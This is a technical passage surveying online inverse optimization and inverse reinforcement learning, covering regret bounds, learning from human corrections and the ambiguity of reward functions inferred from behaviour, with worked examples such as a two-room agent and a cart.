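$$\ell_t(\omega)=\max_{x\in X_t}\omega\cdot x-\omega\cdot x_t,$$

which measures how far the expert's choice falls short of the best option under candidate weights $\omega$. The loss is zero when $\omega$ explains the choice. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, point out that the learner has to exclude all-zero weights, just as in the residual methods.

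### One round by hand

Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.4), the learner's guess is (0.4, 0.6), and the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert picks (1, 0), which is worth 0.6 under the true weights. The learner recommends (0, 1), which is worth 0.4 to the expert, so the regret is 0.2. The suboptimality loss is also 0.2 here, because under the guessed weights the expert's choice is worth 0.4 and the recommendation is worth 0.6.

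The difference $g_t=\hat x_t-x_t$, here (−1, 1), is a gradient of this loss. For any option $x$, $\omega\cdot x-\omega\cdot x_t$ is linear in $\omega$. The loss is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex, and the option that attains the maximum, $\hat x_t$, determines its slope at the guess. A step of 0.15 against the gradient changes the guess to (0.55, 0.45), which selects (1, 0).

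If the same two options come up again, the recommendation matches the choice, so the gradient is zero and the guess doesn't change. Any guess with a first weight above 0.5 has zero regret on this pair, so zero regret doesn't mean that the learner knows the objective. The remaining error can affect the recommendation only when the options change. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1.3), the expert still prefers (1, 0), by 0.6 to 0.52. The learner values (0, 1.3) at 0.585 and recommends it, for a regret of 0.08. The next section covers differences between objectives that would never affect any choice.

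The difficulty comes from corners in the set of options. If the options were all the points on a circle of radius 1, the expert would choose (0.832, 0.555), which is in the same 3 : 2 ratio as the weights, so one observation would be enough. Oki and Sakaue (2026) note in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that this is true of curved sets in general.

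### From the square root to the logarithm

The gradient satisfies

$$(\hat\omega_t-\omega^*)\cdot g_t=\ell_t(\hat\omega_t)+\omega^*\cdot(x_t-\hat x_t),$$

so the left-hand side is the round's suboptimality loss plus its regret, or 0.4 in the example. Neither term can be negative. Unless both are zero, a small enough step against $g_t$ brings the guess closer to the true weights. A step of size $\eta$ changes the squared distance by $-2\eta(\hat\omega_t-\omega^*)\cdot g_t+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$. In the example, the squared distance falls from 0.08 to 0.005.

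Since a squared distance can't fall below zero, adding up these changes over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat\omega_t-\omega^*)\cdot g_t\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta K^2T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two candidate weight vectors and $K$ the largest distance between two options in the same set. Choosing $\eta=D/(K\sqrt T)$ makes the right-hand side $DK\sqrt T$. With $D=K=1$, the total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, an average of 0.01 per round.

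Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced this approach in 2017, using multiplicative weights, which rescale each weight instead of adding to it. The full version, *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (2018), adds the gradient method. When the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, multiplicative updates give a bound of order $\sqrt{T\log d}$, so extra features increase it only slightly.

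No method can beat $\sqrt T$ for arbitrary gradients, but when the expert is optimal, $(\hat\omega_t-\omega^*)\cdot g_t$ is never negative. Every wrong recommendation therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the guess. A learner can keep the remaining region and put its next guess near the middle. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel do this in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021), with regret of order $d^4\log T$.

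Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, reduced this to $d\log T$ by guessing the centre of gravity. Any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side. Their learner first enlarges the region by a margin of $1/T$, and then every round with regret above $1/T$ removes a constant fraction of the enlarged volume. The enlarged region always contains a ball of radius $1/T$, whose volume is proportional to $T^{-d}$, so at most about $d\log T$ rounds can have regret above $1/T$. The other rounds together add at most 1 to the total regret.

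However, the learner has to store every plane. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the method takes at least $d^5T^3$ operations per round. With $d = 5$ features and $T = 1{,}000$ rounds, each recommendation would take about three trillion operations or more.

Their own method achieves the same $d\log T$ with work that doesn't depend on $T$. It uses the online Newton step, which adds $g_tg_t^\top$, suitably scaled, to a running matrix and takes shorter steps in directions that past mistakes have already covered. Write $a_t$ for $(\hat\omega_t-\omega^*)\cdot g_t$. The standard analysis of the Newton step gives, for some constant $c$,

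$$\sum_t a_t\;\le\;\frac{c\,d\log T}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t a_t^2.$$

Because the expert is optimal, $a_t$ lies between 0 and some limit $B$, so $a_t^2\le B\,a_t$. With $\eta=1/(5B)$, the last term is at most a fifth of the left-hand side, and subtracting it from both sides leaves a bound of order $B\,d\log T$. Like the segment method's matrix $W$, the running matrix has $d^2$ entries regardless of the number of rounds.

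Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose each of the first $d$ rounds involves a different feature, whose weight is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random, and the expert can choose one unit of that feature or minus one unit. Earlier rounds contain no information about the new weight, so any learner is wrong half the time, and each mistake adds $2/\sqrt d$ to the regret. The expected total regret is $\sqrt d$. Sakaue and colleagues state the lower bound as order $d$ because the options in their construction get longer as $d$ grows.

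### Bounds that stop growing

A bound of $d\log T$ still allows the total regret to grow without limit. Researchers first removed the logarithm under extra conditions. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya assume that every option is worse than the best one by at least $\Delta$ times the distance between them, and obtain regret of order $1/\Delta^2$.

Oki and Sakaue assume that the options are M-convex, meaning whole-number allocations with a certain exchange property, such as the ways to pick three items out of five. The expert's choice shows that each chosen item has a higher weight than any item that could have replaced it, so the learner needs only the order of the weights. A simple version of the algorithm records each such pair of items. Every mistake reveals at least one new pair, and five items form only ten pairs, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes in this example. A better version uses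 the centre of gravity and has regret of order $d\log d$.

In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) considers integer problems in general. The expert's best option must be unique, and some weights, not necessarily the true ones, must make the expert's choice beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every round. Integer linear programs with a unique optimum and bounded variables automatically satisfy this margin condition. The learner then makes a finite number of mistakes, and its regret is of order $d^2$ times a factor that depends on the range of the variables. Finite regret alone doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes, because mistakes could continue forever while getting smaller.

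Four papers between August and October 2026 then settled the case of arbitrary options. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) obtained regret of order $d$ by tracking mistakes at every scale at once. The number of rounds with regret above $2^{-j}$ grows only in proportion to $dj$, so each further scale contributes about $dj/2^j$ to the total, and these contributions add up to order $d$. But the method chooses options by a vote among a huge number of tests and doesn't estimate the weights, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know the objective.

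In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) matched the bound with a learner that does hold explicit weights, by changing how quickly its running matrix grows. With one weight and the usual updates, the squared step lengths shrink like $1/t$, and their sum grows like $\log T$. Cai and colleagues divide each update by the current step length, so the squares shrink like $1/t^2$ and their sum stays finite. An AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main result from a single prompt, and the researchers verified the proof and extended the applications.

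Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, achieved regret of the optimal order, $\sqrt d$, with a randomised method that again has no explicit weights. Its stated bound is $2^{21}\sqrt d$, which is smaller than Cai and colleagues' bound of about $21d$ only when there are more than ten billion features. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, kept the regret below $13\sqrt d$ by using larger matrix updates. Updates in Cai and colleagues' method have to be small because they are permanent, whereas Gupta and colleagues cancel an update once the guess has moved far enough along its direction. For ten features, Gupta and colleagues' bound is 41 and Cai and colleagues' is 208. A single round can add at most 2 to the regret.

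The table lists the bounds for arbitrary options, without constants, when options and weights have length at most 1. The last column excludes the work of finding the best option for a given set of weights.

| Date | Source | Regret | Explicit weights | Other work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* | $\sqrt T$ | yes | $d$ |
| 2021 | *Contextual Inverse Optimization* | $d^4\log T$ | yes | grows with $T$ |
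| 2021 | Gollapudi and colleagues | $d\log T$ | yes | about $d^5T^3$ |
| 2025 | Sakaue and colleagues | $d\log T$ | yes | $d^2$ and a projection |
| August 2026 | Dewasurendra | $d$ | no | exponential in $d$ |
| September 2026 | Cai and colleagues | $d$ | yes | $d^2$ |
| September 2026 | Sakaue | $\sqrt d$ | no | no polynomial limit known |
| October 2026 | Gupta and colleagues | $\sqrt d$ | yes | $d^2\log T$ on average |

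### When the expert chooses badly

If the expert's choices have nothing to do with $\omega^*$, the learner can't find the best options. The bounds for imperfect experts therefore usually compare the recommendations with what the expert actually chose. Let $\Delta_T$ be the total reward that the expert loses by not choosing optimally. Sakaue and colleagues proved a bound of order

$$d\log T+\sqrt{\Delta_T\,d\log T}$$

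in their 2025 paper on the Newton step. The learner runs about $\log T$ copies of the method with different step sizes and gives more influence to those that do well, so it doesn't need to know $\Delta_T$.

The square root helps when small errors persist. If the expert loses 0.01 in every round, a bound proportional to $\Delta_T$ would allow the learner to lose a similar amount in every round. With the square root, the learner's average loss relative to the expert falls to zero. In November 2026, Sakaue's *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* also removed the logarithms, giving a bound of order $\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt{\Delta_T}$.

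Other regret bounds depend on the number of bad rounds instead. With M-convex options, contradictory choices eventually form a loop, such as $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$. Oki and Sakaue's learner restarts when it finds a loop, and its regret with $C$ bad rounds is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$. The learner doesn't need $C$ as an input, but the weights must all be different.

Cai and colleagues limit the total size of the errors and get a bound of order $d+C$, where $C$ is now that total. Their learner needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance because of the finite bound itself. The squared step lengths have a finite sum, so the guess can travel only a limited total distance, and enough bad feedback early on could push it too far away to ever get back.

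None of these bounds addresses noise in the recorded choice. Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, compare the recorded decision $y_t$ with the optimal one, the remedy that Aswani and colleagues recommend for batches of noisy data. After each observation the learner solves

$$\min_\omega\ \tfrac12\|\omega-\omega_t\|^2+\eta_t\,\|y_t-x(\omega)\|^2,$$

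where $x(\omega)$ is the optimal decision for weights $\omega$. The extra loss compared with the best fixed weights grows like $\sqrt T$, and under further conditions the predictions become as good as the model allows. The theory requires an objective curved enough to have a single best decision, and the update can be a hard problem in itself. For quadratic objectives with constraints, it is a mixed-integer program.

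### Corrections

The proof by Cai and colleagues uses the expert's optimality only to show that the expert's choice is at least as good as the recommendation. Their bound therefore also covers an expert who merely improves on each recommendation, with regret measured against the improved choices. A person gives this kind of feedback when a robot plans the best trajectory for its current weights and the person corrects it to a better one, though not necessarily the best.

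Suppose an arm carries a cup, and its cost has two features, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it plans a motion with feature totals of 0.2 and 0.8. A person pushes it away from the laptop, which changes the totals to 0.3 and 0.5. If the push was an improvement, then

$$0.3\,\omega_1+0.5\,\omega_2\;\le\;0.2\,\omega_1+0.8\,\omega_2,$$

or $\omega_1\le3\omega_2$. For weights that add up to 1, this rules out every $\omega_1$ above 0.75, including the robot's guess.

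Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, use the same comparison to take a gradient step. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It lowers the cost weights of the features that increased, raises those of the features that decreased, and plans again. Ten people tested this on a seven-joint arm in tasks such as keeping a cup upright or away from a laptop. They spent less time and effort on corrections than with an arm that yielded to each push and then returned to its old plan.

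In this method, a harder push changes the weights more, so people can overcorrect, and they have to be more precise as the robot improves. For example, suppose a cart starts at 1 and makes a single move $u$, with cost $q(1+u)^2+ru^2$ and $q+r=1$. The best move is $-q$. If the true $q$ is 0.6 and the robot plans a move of $-0.5$, any correction that ends between $-0.5$ and $-0.7$ is an improvement. Once the robot plans $-0.58$, the correction has to end between $-0.58$ and $-0.62$.

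*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using only the direction of the push. At a planned move of $-0.5$, the derivative of the cost with respect to $u$ is $q-r$. A push towards the target makes $u$ more negative, which reduces the cost only if $q>r$, so the learner restricts $q$ to between 0.5 and 1. It then sets $q$ to 0.75 and plans a move of $-0.75$. The person now pushes back, which restricts $q$ to between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten pushes would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

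The robot's plan is optimal for the guess, so the derivative there is zero and each cut passes exactly through the guess. With more weights, the learner guesses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, and every correction removes at least a fraction $1/d$ of the volume, where $d$ is the number of unknown weights. For four unknown weights, 16 corrections leave at most about 1% of the volume. But a region with little volume can still be long and thin, so some weights may remain uncertain. In a user study with two human–robot games, people succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than with competing methods. The researchers also tested the method on a real quadrotor.

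One push in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the true value of $q$. If the person's first push on the cart is away from the target, the learner rules out every $q$ above 0.5, including the true value of 0.6. Its guesses can then only approach 0.5, however accurate the later pushes are. The gradient method of Bajcsy and colleagues doesn't rule out any values, so later corrections can undo the error.

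### Keyframes

Someone who can't easily correct a motion may still be able to mark a few points it should pass through. In *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations* (2020), Jin, Murphey and colleagues infer a cost function from such keyframes, each with a rough time stamp. The method doesn't require control inputs or a record of the motion between keyframes. It adjusts the cost weights, together with a function that stretches or compresses time, until the optimal trajectory passes close to the keyframes in the right order. The method is nested and computes the gradient with a continuous-time version of Pontryagin differentiable programming. In tests on a simulated arm and a quadrotor, the learned cost functions also worked in conditions the keyframes didn't cover.

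The learner can turn a correction into a linear inequality in the weights because the correction shows which of two motions is better. A keyframe gives only a position to aim for, so it doesn't provide such an inequality. The regret bounds above therefore don't apply to keyframes, and learning from them can get stuck at a local minimum, as with other nested methods.

Flexible timing can also make different cost functions indistinguishable. With $q/r=1$, the endless cart from the earlier sections passes 0.382 after one step and 0.146 after two. With $q/r=0.236$, it covers 38.2% of the remaining distance at each step and passes the same two points after two steps and four. If the learner can stretch time by a factor of two, it cannot tell the two cost functions apart from any number of keyframes from this motion, but with a reliable time stamp one keyframe is enough.

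## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even with exact timing, a known environment and unlimited recordings of an expert who never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the algebra behind this.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose there are finitely many states, the expert follows a deterministic policy and the reward depends only on the state. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ for the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ for the transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ in every state. The value of the expert's policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal when no other action leads, on average, to a better next state:

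$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the same condition for costs, with the inequality reversed.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies it, whatever the expert did, and so does any other constant.

An agent is in one of two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The learner sees the agent go from A to B and stay there. Under this policy, $V(B) = 10R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$. In both rooms the alternative action leads to A, so the policy is optimal if $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Longer recordings of the same behaviour would not constrain the rewards any further.

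### Where the ambiguity comes from

Sometimes the learner has too little data. If the agent never enters a third room, the learner knows only that the room isn't attractive enough to draw the agent in. Krishnamurthy describes an example from economics. Afriat's theorem shows that if some increasing utility function explains a shopper's purchases, then a concave one made of flat pieces explains them too. No finite list of purchases can therefore show that the shopper's true utility is not concave.

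Redundant features, such as $u^2$ and $2u^2$, cause ambiguity of a different kind, which the learner can cure with a shorter list.

Neither remedy helps when two rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere in the environment. The rest of this section mostly covers that case.

### Scaling and shaping

Let the true reward be 1 for each step that starts in B and 0 for each step that starts in A. As with the cart's weights, multiplying both numbers by 5 leaves the best policy unchanged.

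Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Choose any function of state $\Phi$, called the potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The example below uses the two rooms, with potentials of 0 in A and 10 in B.

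| Room and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Value of the action, true | Value of the action, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

Each value assumes that the agent takes the action once and behaves optimally afterwards. Shaping changes neither the better action in each room nor its advantage of 0.9. But the shaped reward describes quite a different goal. The true reward is positive for being in B, whereas the shaped reward is positive for entering B, negative for leaving, and zero for being there.

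Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. A potential of −10 in both rooms, for example, adds 1 to each reward.

### What an imperfectly consistent expert reveals

A perfectly optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much. An entropy-regularised expert, as assumed in maximum causal entropy methods, also takes worse actions, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. Its behaviour therefore reveals more about the reward function, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out exactly how much it reveals.

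Let $\lambda$ be the weight the expert gives to entropy. For a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and for any function of state $v$, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Even a perfectly known policy does not determine $v$, so the learner can freely choose one number per state. For example, with 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

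With $\lambda = 1$ and the true reward above, the agent heads for B 71% of the time from either room. Several choices of $v$ give quite different rewards that all produce this policy.

| $v(A)$, $v(B)$ | Resulting reward |
|---|---|
| 12.41, 13.41 | 1 for each step that starts in B (the true reward) |
| 12.41, 3.41 | 9 for entering B, −9 for leaving it |
| 0, 0 | −0.34 for heading to B, −1.24 for heading to A |

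The last row describes an agent that doesn't look beyond the next step. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly assume such an agent.

Newer theorems cover more general settings, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. In this setting, the learner can recover the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the shaping ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data is.

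A learner can often remove this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, this assumption forces $v(B) - v(A) = 1$ and gives the true reward up to a constant. The assumption is also partly testable, because it implies that the agent favours B equally strongly from both rooms. If the agent headed for B 71% of the time from A but 60% from B, no state-only reward would fit.

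But in some environments, behaviour doesn't determine the reward even under this assumption. Suppose an agent chooses a workplace every morning and a place to sleep every evening, with a discount factor of 0.9. Raising the reward of every morning state by 9 and lowering that of every evening state by 10 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, since $9 - 0.9\times10 = 0$. Cao and colleagues show that, when actions have definite results, the state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the states don't separate into groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation, like the mornings and evenings here.

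### The cart again

The earlier sections recovered the cart's ratio $q/r$ from a few steps because the learner's list contained only $x^2$ and $u^2$. Add the product $xu$ and the answer is no longer unique. Since $x_{k-1} = x_k - u_k$,

$$x_k^2 - x_{k-1}^2 = 2x_ku_k - u_k^2,$$

and over the whole run the left-hand side adds up to $-x_0^2$, whatever the inputs. Subtracting it from the true cost $x^2 + u^2$ gives $x^2 - 2xu + 2u^2$. This new cost charges for the cart's position before each move instead of after it, and its optimal policy is still to cover 61.8% of the distance. The recovery matrix can't reach the required rank, just as with $u^2$ and $2u^2$, although none of the three features is a copy of another. Dropping $xu$ restores a unique answer, which is right only if the expert's cost has no such term.

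Cao and colleagues prove the general version for one-dimensional linear systems with random disturbances, discounting and an entropy-regularised expert. A quadratic reward in one state and one input has six coefficients. The expert's policy is a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state, so observing it gives only the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance. These three numbers leave three degrees of freedom in the reward.

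The choice of cost function matters once the system changes. If the cart has the motor from the first section, which is four times as strong, the best policy under the true cost covers 94% of the distance in the first step. A learner using $x^2 - 2xu + 2u^2$ instead computes a policy that overshoots the target by 17% of the distance at every step and has twice the true cost of the best policy.

### The feasible reward set

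Krishnamurthy concludes that the learner should estimate a set of utility functions, because a single best estimate is not useful. For Markov decision processes, this set is called the feasible reward set, and it contains every reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe it with linear constraints. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states and $d_E(s,a)$ the expert's occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1. A reward $r$ is feasible if there is a function of state $v$ such that

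$$v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big] \ge r(s,a) \;\text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) = \sum_{s,a} d_E(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The inequalities make $v$ at least as large as the value that any policy can reach. The equation requires the expert to reach it. (Relaxing the equation allows for an imperfect expert, which the next section takes up.)

For an optimal agent that starts in A, goes to B and stays there, eliminating $v$ leaves two inequalities:

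$$r(A,\text{stay}) \le 0.1\,r(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\,r(B,\text{stay}), \qquad r(B,\text{move}) \le 1.9\,r(B,\text{stay}) - 0.9\,r(A,\text{move}).$$

The true reward and the shaped one both satisfy the inequalities, and any constant reward satisfies them with equality. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This fixes the scale and excludes the all-zero reward, but a constant reward of 1/4 for each state-action pair still meets all the conditions.

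### Choosing one reward

Planning usually requires a single reward, so the learner needs a rule for choosing one from the set. Ng and Russell choose the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Economists often set the reward of one action to zero in every state. Maximum entropy determines how the expert behaves but determines the reward only up to shaping. A simple choice is then the logarithm of the policy, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule instead. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the reward with the simplest structure, meaning few nonzero entries or low rank.

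A Bayesian learner uses a prior to average over the rewards that fit the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this prior can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. In the two-room example, if all four rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the four possible policies are optimal with these probabilities.

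| Policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| go to B and stay there | 34% |
| go to A and stay there | 34% |
| change rooms at every step | 29% |
| stay in whichever room the agent starts in | 3% |

Staying put is rarely optimal because the rewards for staying in A and in B would have to be almost equal. Otherwise, walking to the better room yields more reward overall.

Lazzati and Metelli bound the optimal values and the differences between actions, instead of the rewards. Under a uniform prior on the resulting region, every deterministic policy is equally likely. They use the centroid, or average, of the feasible rewards in this region. As with Ramachandran and Amir's average, planning with the centroid minimises the average loss over those rewards. They compare this with picking any reward that fits, which they consider too optimistic, and with guarding against the worst one, which can be too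 cautious and is hard to compute.

The centroids have simple formulas, up to scale and a constant. For an optimal expert, the reward in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ minus the log-probability of the most probable action in that state.

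Lazzati and Metelli's bound requires about 60 demonstrations to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence when an optimal expert visits 20 states and the rarest of them appears in a tenth of all demonstrations. The centroid is the average of a set that the researchers chose, so finding it exactly doesn't mean finding the expert's objective. They say they don't assume that the expert's reward came from their prior.

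Applied to the agent in the two rooms, four of these rules give the following rewards. The log-policy row assumes the entropy-regularised agent.

| Rule | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest margin, state-only, between −1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying always earns 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
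| Centroid for an optimal expert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting the reward for doing nothing to zero gives exactly the misleading shaped reward from before, even though the rule looks harmless. The choice of rule is a convention, so the reward it produces is not a finding about what the agent wants.

### When the wrong reward matters

Suppose the agent acts by pressing buttons, and someone swaps the wiring so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. With the true reward, the agent's best plan from A is to press "stay" once, which takes it to B, and then press "move" forever. This plan has a value of 9.

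A learner that uses the reward with zero for staying presses "move" in A at every step. That reward assigns 9 to each press, but the learner never leaves the room and earns nothing. The log-policy reward and the centroid lead to the same mistake. In this environment they do no better than behaviour cloning, which would also press "move", even though transfer was the main argument for learning a reward. Only the margin rule succeeds, because its assumption that rewards depend on the room alone happens to be true. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed every arrow on a 10-by-10 grid, the policy from their centroid similarly tended to replay the expert's actions.

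The shaped reward would still lead to the right plan if the learner knew the potential and applied it to the room the agent actually reaches. The problem arises because the old data contain no case in which the agent presses "move" in A and ends up in A, so those data don't determine the reward for that transition.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about rewards that can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any function $L(s,a)$, there is a reward that fits the old environment exactly as well as the true one, but whose average over next states in the new environment equals $L(s,a)$ wherever the dynamics have changed. Data from the old environment therefore place no limit on the average reward for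 those state-action pairs. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state, so an assumption that excludes them can restore some guarantees.

Changing only the discount factor can make a shaped reward produce the wrong plan. With a potential of 20 in B instead of 10, the shaped reward is 18 for entering B, −1 for staying there and −19 for leaving. At the original discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is still to go to B. At 0.99, the penalties for staying in B add up to nearly 100, so the best plan from A is to stay in A, although going to B is still best under the true reward.

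Most of the ambiguity about the reward function is harmless in the original environment. Skalse and colleagues compare what a data source leaves uncertain about the reward function with what an application requires. If all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the application, the learner can use any of them. Their results include cases with unlimited data from one environment.

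| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| all optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert | shaping, and how the reward is divided among possible next states |
| noisy comparisons of any two segments | rewards of impossible transitions |
| noiseless comparisons of any two segments | the same, and at least the scale |

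The first three kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons may not be, because they give only the order of the segments, and planning under uncertainty also requires knowing how large the differences are. When comparisons are noisy, a judge who can hardly tell two segments apart chooses each about half the time, so the choice frequencies show how large the difference is.

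Segment comparisons can also distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Suppose a judge compares one step of staying in A with one step of staying in B. The true rewards differ by 1, so a judge with a noise parameter of 1 prefers B 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, both steps are worth 0 and the judge would prefer B half the time. Comparisons of complete trajectories that begin in the same state can't make this distinction, because shaping changes both totals equally. Segment comparisons can make it only if the judge scores what happens inside the segment and ignores where it leads.

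### Which new data help

More recordings from one environment make the estimated policy more accurate but do not constrain $v$ any further. Once the learner knows that the agent heads for B 71% of the time, a million more recordings only make that figure more precise. To learn more about the reward, the learner has to observe the agent acting on the same reward under different conditions.

An expert with a different discount factor is one possibility. Suppose a second agent has the same reward and entropy weight but a discount factor of 0.5. It heads for B 62% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 0.9 for the patient agent and 0.5 for the impatient one. Write $i$ for the immediate advantage of heading to B, and $\Delta$ for the advantage of being in B at the next step. Both have the same size for the two agents here, so

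$$i + 0.9\,\Delta = 0.9, \qquad i + 0.5\,\Delta = 0.5,$$

which gives $i = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$. The agents don't gain anything by entering B. They go there because being there is worth 1 more per step, as the true reward says.

Cao and colleagues prove that two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their environments or discount factors differ enough. The learner can check this condition in advance with a rank test on the known transition probabilities. In their one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem, two different discount factors are always enough. In a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, they initially gave the learner only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95. Six runs from different starting points all reproduced the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. When they added the policy for a discount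 factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant and small numerical errors.

In practice, the two discount factors must differ substantially, because a small difference magnifies errors in the log-odds. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds changes $\Delta$ by 0.025. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes $\Delta$ by 1, which is as large as $\Delta$ itself. The learner also needs the correct values of both discount factors. If it uses 0.6 for the impatient agent instead of 0.5, it gets $\Delta = 1.33$ and a nonexistent penalty of 0.3 for entering B. With people, the assumption that two experts share a reward may be the hardest to defend.

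Changing the dynamics avoids the need for a second person. Crossing the wires, which exposed the bad rewards, would also supply the missing data. Under the true reward, the agent in A would press "stay" 71% of the time, while under the reward with zero for staying it would almost always press "move".

Seeing the end of a task can also help identify the reward. Suppose the agent has only two steps and receives no reward afterwards. On the last step it chooses at random, since its reward depends only on the room it is already in. On the first step it heads for B 71% of the time. The learner can infer from the last choice that the actions themselves earn nothing, and from the first that B is worth 1 more than A. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this to work in general. The reward must be the same at every step, and the learner must know the reward at the end. A learner that sees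 only segments from the middle of an endless task doesn't have this information.

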